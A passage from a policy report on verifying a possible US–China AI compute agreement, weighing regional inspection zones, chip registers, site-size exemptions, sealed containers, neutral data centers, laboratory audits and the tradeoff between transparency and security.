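Inspectors would become more likely to find a site as the years passed. If opened zones stayed open and the parties drew three more each year, a site that did not move would have a 60 percent chance of discovery by the second year and 90 percent by the third. By the fourth year the whole country would be open, and the agreement would no longer be regional. The parties could instead close the zones again and draw three new ones from all ten each year. This would keep most of the country closed at any moment, and the chance of discovery over three years would be about 66 percent.

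The drawback for the host is that it cannot choose a region to protect. Any given zone, including the one with its most secret clusters, has a three in ten chance of being opened to inspection in the first draw. If the parties exempt that zone, a cheater will know it can build there without being inspected.

For AI compute, the zones would need to hold similar amounts of declared computing power, not similar amounts of land. The assumption that nothing moves would hold better for chips than for the work they do. Moving installed chips would require trucks, which satellites or guards might detect. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in under three minutes. The saved state of an unfinished training run is several times larger but could still leave the zone within half an hour.

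A draw could therefore work well for finding hidden chips, whose presence would be evidence enough, but badly for catching forbidden work on declared ones. Catching that work would require a digital equivalent of the 1962 American plan's guard against movement, such as recorders already running on the cables of every declared data center before the draw.

### Where the compute is and who uses it

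Inspections confined to the United States and China could cover roughly four-fifths of AI compute, if an agreement opened all of both countries to inspectors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.

However, the location of AI chips does not determine who owns or uses them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of their data centers are abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. So a region's chips may belong to a company from a second country and run models for a customer in a third.

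US export controls have already tested a rule that stops at a border. As the US tightened limits on chip sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in a neighboring country. Unlike Soviet tanks, which had to cross the Urals physically, the chips never entered China, and only instructions and results crossed the border.

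*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes one such arrangement, a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 advanced chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

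The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centers would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reported that about three-quarters of this remote capacity was in Southeast Asia, and that the institute expected the overall share to reach 31 percent by the end of 2027. On these figures, inspectors with access to every building in China would miss almost a quarter of the computing available to Chinese companies, including the roughly 18 percent located in Southeast Asia.

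The institute cautioned that the estimate is uncertain because cloud providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much capacity each one uses, and Chinese companies publish very little about it (quoted in iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips*, 2026). The forecast for 2027 also predates a new American rule intended to stop the practice.

*China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (Financial Times, 2025) reports that Chinese companies are barred from sending private data out of the country, so a model customized on a Chinese client's own records must be trained in China. This keeps some commercial work inside a Chinese inspection zone. But a developer could still train a general model abroad on data it could lawfully export, and the state could waive its own rule if it wanted training done elsewhere.

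Chips cross borders too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz treats the gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, although mismatched trade records can have innocent causes. Separately, for Epoch AI, Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute. If that is right, a zone boundary would have to stop smuggling that existing customs controls have not.

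### Following the user across borders

The United States responded in November 2026 with a rule that depends less on where the chips are. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals the full computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centers are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the work among buildings.

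The rule can also apply to chips that left the United States earlier. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data center operator needs a new authorization if it later starts using those chips to serve a restricted customer above the threshold. The Soviet transfers of 1989 and 1990 succeeded because the European treaty counted only what was inside the zone at signature. An AI agreement could close that gap by counting chips from an earlier date and tracking them afterwards.

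A boundary based on users also has weaknesses. Tan points out that shell companies can hide a customer's owner, private networks can hide its location, and a developer can split a training run across several providers. The rule still allowed Chinese companies to lease data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States, so leasing there may be less attractive than it seems.

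The rule is also unilateral. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A treaty could apply the same idea with China's agreement by requiring each party to declare the large blocks of compute its companies use anywhere, much as comprehensive nuclear safeguards cover material under a state's control abroad.

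The same problem arises in reverse when American companies build overseas, since a Chinese inspector in Virginia would see nothing of an American cluster in Asia or the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls it a central and increasingly political question whether power shortages and permitting delays will push a meaningful share of frontier compute out of the United States. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad. He argued that China would take over the centers, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. This was not settled policy, as he gave no tax rate or timetable and had not yet discussed the idea with his team, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas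 Data Centres* (2026).

If both American measures took full effect, they would make territorial inspection simpler, though neither is meant to, because more of the compute that American companies use would be in the United States and more of what Chinese companies use would be in China. The opposite could happen if the tax is never imposed and Chinese customers find new intermediaries. An inspection zone agreed in 2026 would depend on trade policies that either government could change within months.

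### The consent of third countries

Inspectors could reach offshore compute only if the countries that host it agreed, as Belgium, Italy and others did for the INF Treaty. Recent events suggest some would. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his government could facilitate American checks on companies there and knew exactly how data centers in Singapore were using advanced chips. American officials had already made an on-site check at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, in June 2025, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

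The same report shows that sales records can misstate where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country. An inspectorate that used sales figures to choose its zones would send far too many inspectors to Singapore.

Malaysia's position is less clear. Its second finance minister said "We will comply" with the relevant country's rules, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These disclosures would give inspectors a starting point but would not show who the users are. By mid-2026, operators had signed agreements for 8.4 gigawatts of power for Malaysian data centers. Analysts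 cited in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth* linked about 30 percent of this to companies headquartered in the US and said the remaining users were "less clear".

This cooperation is weak evidence of what a treaty could obtain. Singapore and Malaysia want a continued supply of American chips, and Washington has said it may penalize countries that tolerate evasion. They have agreed to help the supplier check its own goods. Under a reciprocal agreement, they would also have to admit Chinese inspectors, including to sites that Amazon, Google or Microsoft run. Hosting both rivals would cause the two governments political trouble, and neither has an obvious reason to accept that without something in return. Tan expects objections even to customer checks, because they cost host countries revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure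 on their soil.

Data center operators might do some of the work of inspectors instead. Several proposals would have them enforce governments' rules on their AI customers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, uses a dataset of 775 non-US projects to study the idea. An American operator in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most new data centers, must follow American as well as Malaysian law, so the US government could require it to keep customer records. The Chinese government could do the same with Alibaba's data centers there. Each government would then have assurances from a company that answers to its rival, which is better than nothing but much weaker than inspection. There would be no such assurances for operators from countries outside the agreement.

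### Fixed zones, random zones and tracked chips

Chip tracking and satellites could cover some of what a zone leaves out. Suppose that together they had a 40 percent chance of exposing each hidden site, wherever it was (an invented figure). The ten-zone example, with three zones open, then gives these chances of finding at least one site:

| Design | One hidden site | Hidden sites in two zones |
|---|---|---|
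| Fixed zone, known in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Random zone, drawn after declarations | 30% | 53% |
| Fixed zone with tracking and satellites | 40% | 64% |
| Random zone with tracking and satellites | 58% | 83% |

The figures assume that a cheater facing a fixed zone builds outside it, and that tracking succeeds or fails at each site independently. They also depend heavily on the assumption that tracking and satellites expose 40 percent of hidden sites. A fixed zone with their support would match a random draw without it only if they exposed about three in ten. If they exposed one in five, the fixed zone would do worse.

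It is uncertain whether AI compute inspection could be confined to certain regions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, not as enough to verify compliance alone. Chip tracking looks more promising for regional limits than for individual buildings. Location checks accurate only to within a few hundred miles could often distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait. A chip register would also be easier to set up because supply is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. For now, an agreement could therefore track much of the new supply through American companies, but not chips already smuggled or those China makes for itself.

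All four designs look for hidden chips, so none would detect a Chinese or American developer doing forbidden work on chips that a third country openly hosts. Detecting that would require declarations of who uses the chips and some check on the computing itself, with the host country's consent. An agreement could still begin with a fixed region if its members only wanted to check declared sites against their declarations. To support a limit on either country's total compute, the agreement would need at least a random draw and a register that tracks chips across the region's boundary, and the counting would have to start before negotiators announced the boundary.

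## Could inspection be confined to certain data centers?

States could also open their whole territory but let inspectors into only some of its data centers. They could exempt small sites or military sites, inspect only the sites on an agreed list, or use a few specially built facilities for the most sensitive work. Each option would protect something the host cares about but leave places where a violation could go undetected. How much that matters depends on the rule being checked, because a few thousand uninspected chips could be too few to break one limit on training but more than enough to break another.

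### Exempting small sites

A size threshold would spare universities, hospitals and small companies from inspection and keep the number of visits manageable. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to large-scale computing, partly so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller projects. However, a developer can evade a threshold by dividing a large job among sites that all fall below it.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations and exempts any site with fewer than 10,000 chips. A developer has 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the chips perform:

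100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

This training run breaks the limit, and if all the chips were in one building, inspectors could go there. But ten exempt sites can hold up to 99,990 chips, so eleven are enough for the whole run, with about 9,100 chips in each. The training would still be illegal, but inspectors would have no right to make routine visits to any of the sites.

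A lower threshold would force the developer to use more sites, but each would be harder to find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates how hard it would be to find data centers of different sizes. The table shows these estimates alongside the number of exempt sites needed to hold 100,000 chips.

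| Exempt sites | Sites needed for 100,000 chips | Difficulty of finding a site near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 chips | 11 | Probably fairly easy |
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | 101 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 chips | 1,011 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 chips or fewer | 6,250 | Harder still |

Scher had been less optimistic a year earlier, in a 2024 report with Thiergart. They judged that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. They calculated that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, each of the eleven sites in the example would draw about 11 megawatts. The world already had around 500 data centers with capacities above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate they cite, and most data center power went to work other than AI. Analysts might therefore see all eleven buildings in satellite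 images and have no reason to suspect them.

The threshold also has to suit the limit on training. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about 300 times less than the run in the example. A single exempt site with 9,999 chips would exceed that limit in three days, without using the other ten. A threshold of 10,000 chips makes some sense for an agreement that restricts only the largest runs, but it would make a strict limit almost meaningless.

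Even a well-chosen threshold would go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two, and 16 in just under six. Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as the training itself. An agreement without such a restriction would need a procedure for lowering the threshold, and each reduction would subject more operators to inspection.

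### Training across several sites

The eleven-site example assumes that distant data centers can train one model together. In the most common arrangement, each site keeps a copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange their changes to the model's weights, combine them and continue from the same point. Google trained its early Gemini models this way across more than one data center. Public estimates cited by Scher and Thiergart suggest that it used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 of its own chips, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 in all.

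Google had fast private links between its sites, but a covert project might not. Sending a full set of changes for a two-terabyte model over a 25-gigabit link takes about 11 minutes. If the project paused to do this after every few seconds of computing, its chips would be idle almost all the time. Pausing once every six hours would take up only about 3 percent of the time, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the model might learn less from each operation.

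The verification proposals of 2025 don't settle how large the total loss would be. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes it will be minimal. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this a pessimistic assumption, chosen so that their methods would still work if small data centers had to be monitored too. For a run split among 20 sites, Scher and Thiergart used a penalty of 30 percent as an illustration, and thought a state set on cheating could easily tolerate it.

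The result does not depend much on the exact size of the penalty, though. With a 30 percent penalty, the eleven sites would need 117 days instead of 90, or the developer could finish on time with 130,000 chips at 14 sites. If splitting the run doubled the work, 21 sites could still finish it in 90 days. A threshold of 10,000 chips would not give much protection against a well-funded government unless the penalty were very large. The penalty could matter more at a threshold of 16 chips, where the run would have to be split across thousands of tiny clusters.

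Negotiators could try to close the gap by counting linked sites as one. Under MIRI's draft, chips in different places count as a single cluster if fast connections join them or they work on the same job. But an inspector can't tell whether two exempt sites are working together without learning about their connections or work, which the exemption was supposed to keep private. A rule that counted all of one owner's chips together would be easier to check from sales records, but a government could spread a secret project among several companies.

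Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside, which could carry the text that users send and receive but not the exchanges needed for training. This would take only small changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Inspectors would still have to visit and monitor the hardware, so small sites would still be inspected, but more lightly.

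### Inspecting only a list of declared sites

Limiting inspections to a list of declared sites, like the one in the INF Treaty, would keep inspectors out of every other building in the country, including any undeclared data center. The list's value would depend on how much each party had to report about its chips.

Scher and colleagues propose a register of chips, which each party would have to submit within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update at least every 90 days. It would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so an owner could not report working chips as scrap and send them to a hidden site.

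A register makes some violations easier to prove. If an inspector finds a chip that should be registered but isn't, that is a breach, whatever the chip was used for. Harack and colleagues add that because the number of chips is limited, each one that inspectors account for leaves fewer that a party could be using elsewhere. This argument depends on an accurate estimate of the total number of chips.

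Challenge inspections would be the main way to check places missing from the register. Under MIRI's draft, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No party would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. That might be enough to check eleven suspicious buildings identified by intelligence agencies, but far too few to search thousands of small clusters.

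The approval rule in MIRI's draft is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, and the first members would be the United States and China, the two countries with the most chips. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would still keep inspectors out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

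The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging people to report violations. It would protect employees, suppliers and officials who reveal hidden chips, and offer asylum to them and their families. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it. But Harack and colleagues expect such programs to work better in open settings than in secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives.

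### Exempting military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out. A visit could show a rival where to aim a missile or a cyberattack, and what a cluster is computing may be even more sensitive. A permanent exemption for all military sites would protect these secrets but give a government an obvious place to break the agreement.

Harack and colleagues suggest letting each state exempt a small number of sites or computing jobs from some kinds of scrutiny at first, then reducing the number. They point out that even the exemptions would reveal information. For example, if a state used all of them on very large sites, others could estimate how much of its computing served the military. States might accept that disclosure to get an early agreement, but an agency that wanted to hide the scale of its AI program would not.

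Any such allowance should limit the number of chips as well as the number of sites, because one exempt site with 100,000 chips could carry out the entire run in the earlier example. With an allowance of 5,000 chips, the same run would take almost five years, but those chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in six days. Exemptions are therefore much easier to fit into an agreement that covers only the largest training runs than into a near-total halt.

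A state could also declare its secret sites without immediately revealing them. It would record their locations and contents in a file and publish a short digital fingerprint of the file, so that it couldn't later change the file undetected. When it disclosed parts of the file, the other side could check them against the fingerprint. Harack and colleagues warn that the original file might contain lies that others might discover only much later, so they would want some of the disclosures to be random or chosen by the other side. The delay before disclosure could start long and shorten as the parties gained confidence.

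Scher and colleagues would not exempt military clusters, but their draft allows lighter physical access at sites that matter for national security, with fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. If the monitoring could not provide enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement might become less viable if parties thought it unfair to treat sites differently. The sites with the fewest human inspectors would also rely most on monitoring devices that don't yet exist in a secure form.

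Governments could avoid some of these disputes by deciding early where to put their chips. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from advanced weapons and the factories that make them, because an inspector would see mostly racks and cables in an ordinary AI data center but could learn a great deal in a weapons laboratory. Separation would not protect the information on the chips, and Harack and colleagues accept that some sites will inevitably be close together. But any government can start separating sites without waiting for a treaty, and that would be cheaper than moving a data center after negotiators had agreed that it would be inspected.

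### Sealed containers

Some military users would want to hide even the location of their chips. For them, Harack and colleagues propose building small data centers inside standard shipping containers. Both sides would examine the hardware at a joint facility, seal the container, and fit it with sensors to detect tampering. The host could then take it anywhere. The container would send monitoring data through a network the host controlled, so the other side could check the chips without learning where they were. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back for another inspection.

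This design separates a chip's location from its activity, which an ordinary visit reveals together. It could suit a military that is willing to prove it is following a rule but fears an attack on its computers. It would not find containers that the host never brought in for inspection, so it would still need a chip register and some way to look for undeclared hardware.

The paper describes three weaknesses, the first of which is that the monitoring data could reveal the location. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, note exactly when the sensors in the container reacted, and repeat this from other places until it had worked out the position. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce the danger, but they might also make tampering harder to detect, since the rival would have less information about what was happening inside.

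Repairs are another difficulty, because AI chips fail often and nobody could open a sealed container to replace one. The host would have to carry spare capacity, accept falling performance, or return the container to the joint facility. The third weakness is that some militaries may refuse to let anyone check their computations in detail, even by automated means. Harack and colleagues call the whole proposal highly speculative.

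They also consider allowing containers only to run finished models, while all major training would take place in large data centers at known locations. Containers are poorly suited to major training anyway. If each held 144 chips (an invented figure), a developer would need 695 of them to match the 100,000-chip run, with slow and closely watched links between them. The arrangement might also make a surprise attack less attractive, since a state that lost its training centers would still have its hidden containers. But it rests on the assumption that running models cannot change the balance of power as much as training them can. That is doubtful in 2026, when AI agents already do a growing share of AI research.

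### Neutral data centers

A neutral data center would be a facility under neutral control, probably in a third country, that both sides had checked and could monitor. In the main design by Harack and colleagues, it would examine records of computing done elsewhere. The operator of an ordinary data center would publish digital fingerprints of its work as it took place, and later send the full, encrypted records to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the fingerprints, run the other side's tests on them, release only the results, and delete the data.

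This would reduce how much inspectors had to see in a country's own data centers. They would still need to examine and keep monitoring the hardware there, because the fingerprints would be worthless if some chips were not connected to the recording system. But they would not need to read the operator's code or data. The neutral site could be quite small, since it would check the work without repeating all of it.

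A more ambitious version would move training itself to neutral sites. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, and the records would never have to leave the building. Each state would also have a reason to stay in the agreement, since leaving would risk the chips it had placed there. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move their chips gradually and in equal steps. Inspectors would still need to check the chips each state kept at home, because a state could otherwise use the neutral site for permitted work and train a forbidden model in its own territory.

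Security is the main weakness that Harack and colleagues acknowledge. A building that held the most valuable AI secrets of two rivals would attract the best-resourced spies in the world, and no publicly known method can reliably protect a data center against them. Inspection and monitoring by both sides would make the site harder to protect. The host country could also seize it. Each side might therefore want the right to erase or destroy the computers in an emergency, which would make a false alarm expensive. Harack and colleagues think that construction could begin at once, but they treat the feasibility of a secure neutral site as one of the main open questions for AI verification, and several of their other methods depend on having such a site.

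### Covering almost every chip

The proposals with the widest coverage avoid most of these exemptions by including nearly all AI chips. MIRI's draft applies to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one job. Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared, continuously monitored facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

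Scher and colleagues derived the figure of 16 from their limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Few hobbyists own that many. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to combine many small clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little for even one copy of a model with a trillion two-byte weights. To train such a model, a cheater would have to split each copy across several clusters, which would then need to exchange data far more often.

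The rule would cover data centers much smaller than outsiders could find on their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably locate data centers with around 10,000 chips. Between that size and 16 chips, the agreement would depend on each government searching its own territory with sales records, interviews and police powers, while foreign inspectors observed. They acknowledge that this might not be enough if a government deliberately undermined its own search. They also consider starting with the largest sites and moving down in stages, which would let inspections expand as inspectors' capacity grew but give states more time to hide smaller sites.

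The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set a similar goal in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. The group recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would eventually apply worldwide. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. It would go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

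Coverage of 99 percent would still leave out enough chips for two of the 100,000-chip runs in the earlier example, since one percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide is 202,000. Those chips would pose little danger if they were spread among thousands of unrelated owners, but if one government had deliberately kept them off its declaration, the agreement could fail while still meeting its coverage target.

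Friedman disputes the plan's description of this monitoring as "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of how many chips it had, along with the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the bodies that settled disputes. The first declaration matters most, because even perfect monitoring of the declared chips would not detect any that a party had left out. Friedman adds that the plan would require inspections of facilities linked to the military, and that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still refuse.

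According to Friedman, the project concedes some of this. Its assessment of verification found that work on physical inspection and honest reporting had not started or was behind schedule. Individual authors gave Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and estimated a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Admitting this makes the project more candid, but it doesn't solve the problem of the first declaration.

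Scher and colleagues offered a partial answer in 2025. They expected each side to assume that the other was hiding chips, so they rejected voluntary declarations as sufficient for an agreement. Under their draft, investigators would check each declaration against production and sales records, intelligence and inspection results. A false declaration would then have to match evidence that the declaring government did not control.

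That evidence would have to establish the total number of chips to within about half of 1 percent to rule out a secret stock of 100,000 among 20.2 million. The task would be easier in a country with only two million chips, where the same secret stock would be 5 percent of the total. Records for newly made chips might be accurate enough if inspectors monitored the factories, but records for older chips probably would not be, because owners have resold, smuggled and scrapped them for years. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest early in an agreement and would weaken as the older chips wore out.

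Plan A proposes its own version of the specially built site, with Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily destroy them. It calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". Harack and colleagues similarly argue that chips in neutral territory give a state a reason to stay in an agreement. Friedman replies that one side could be tempted to attack or seize the exposed data centers first, especially during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, and these data centers could not. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests.

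Friedman would begin with much narrower measures, such as managed access to declared civilian clusters and joint tests for a few catastrophic capabilities. Inspecting only declared civilian sites would be easier to negotiate and could show that those sites were following the rules. But it could not support a limit on a country's total computing, because it would not cover military and undeclared sites.

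### Inspecting laboratories instead

Inspectors could also monitor the organizations that develop AI instead of the buildings that hold the chips. Chennery and colleagues' recommendation to begin with government oversight of AI laboratories is consistent with this approach. An auditor inside a laboratory could read its plans, talk to its researchers and learn about computing it rented abroad. The eleven exempt sites in the earlier example might look unrelated from outside, but somebody would have to design and coordinate the training run. An auditor in a laboratory might also notice a new method that needed far fewer chips, which counting hardware would not reveal.

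MIRI's draft adds a limited form of this to its chip controls. The United States and China could place auditors in selected high-risk organizations, including former AI companies, interview researchers, and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and note a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Monitoring a group of that size is much easier than searching for every cluster of 17 chips.

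Baker and colleagues find that interviews and whistleblower programs need less preparation than new monitoring devices, but they consider the effectiveness of these methods unclear. A government could let auditors into its well-known laboratories and set up a secret team elsewhere. Harack and colleagues note that it is very hard for a state to prove that no such team exists. Undeclared data centers pose the same problem, but a secret team might be easier to hide, since a few dozen researchers don't need a building with its own power supply.

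Laboratory inspection would also expose more secrets. An inspector who counts chips learns little about how a model works, but an auditor who attends research meetings could learn the methods a company most wants to protect. Harack and colleagues point out that operators can erase a computer's memory after a test but not a person's. They consider barring people who have examined sensitive material from working for any government or major AI company for several years. They add that in extreme cases such people might have to live and work in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most situations.

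## How much symmetry would the United States and China need?

Any inspection thorough enough to show that a rival is complying will also reveal other things about it. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on how much each reveals, as well as how many sites each opens. The same rules would affect them differently because their AI industries differ in size, ownership and openness. Officials of both countries have spoken of reciprocity since September 2026, but only in general terms that don't specify what it would mean for inspection.

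### Why inspection can make an agreement unsafe

Two rivals could save money on weapons by agreeing to the balance of power they would reach anyway. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely do this because inspectors would also see things other than cheating. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could admit enough inspectors to make cheating visible.

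An agreement has to meet two requirements. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worth trying. The second, the security requirement, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it had learned. Greater access makes cheating easier to catch but also reveals more, so the transparency requirement sets a minimum level of access and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of access meets both requirements.

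In their model, the minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out a factor that discounts future payoffs, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other side could offer for compliance, *G* is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 20 percent (all invented figures). Monitors then need at least a 63 percent chance of detection. If λ rises to 25 percent, they need 87 percent. Better AI training methods could raise λ, since a cheater could finish sooner with the same hidden chips.

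The formula assumes that everyone learns of a successful effort immediately, because the cheater wants to use its new strength in bargaining. That is less certain for AI, because a government could train a model secretly and use it for months without announcing it. Monitors would then need a higher chance of catching the training itself.

A looser limit needs less monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that cheating on a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons changes the balance of power less than cheating on a ban. Similarly, an agreement to declare only the largest training runs could work with less access than a near-total halt would require.

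The maximum depends on what other secrets are kept near the thing being limited. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, since civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

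Iraq, a more extreme case, had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the programs and protected him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

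These cases are good evidence that governments weigh assurance against exposure, but weaker evidence that this tradeoff decided the outcome, because officials who oppose a limit for other reasons can also cite security, as Finkelstein suspected during the Cold War. The basic model has only one state that might arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both might. An agreement between the United States and China would thus need monitoring that is thorough enough and safe enough in both directions.

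### Fear, doubt and demands for access

Daley applies this argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. The aim would be to give warning, not to cap either country's abilities. Even so, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. A rival could use the same facts to work out how fast the country could mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks were and which sites supported national security work.

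Daley adds that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, so the other government is less sure that the first is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

AI could speed up this cycle. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in monitoring data might also work out a laboratory's schedule from it. Governments would also have to consider what future software could extract from records a rival had stored, so improvements in the software could make governments less willing to be monitored.

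Opponents of a nuclear test ban used doubts about whether cheating could be detected. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but the method's usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Opponents of an AI agreement could make similar use of every new way to split a training run among sites.

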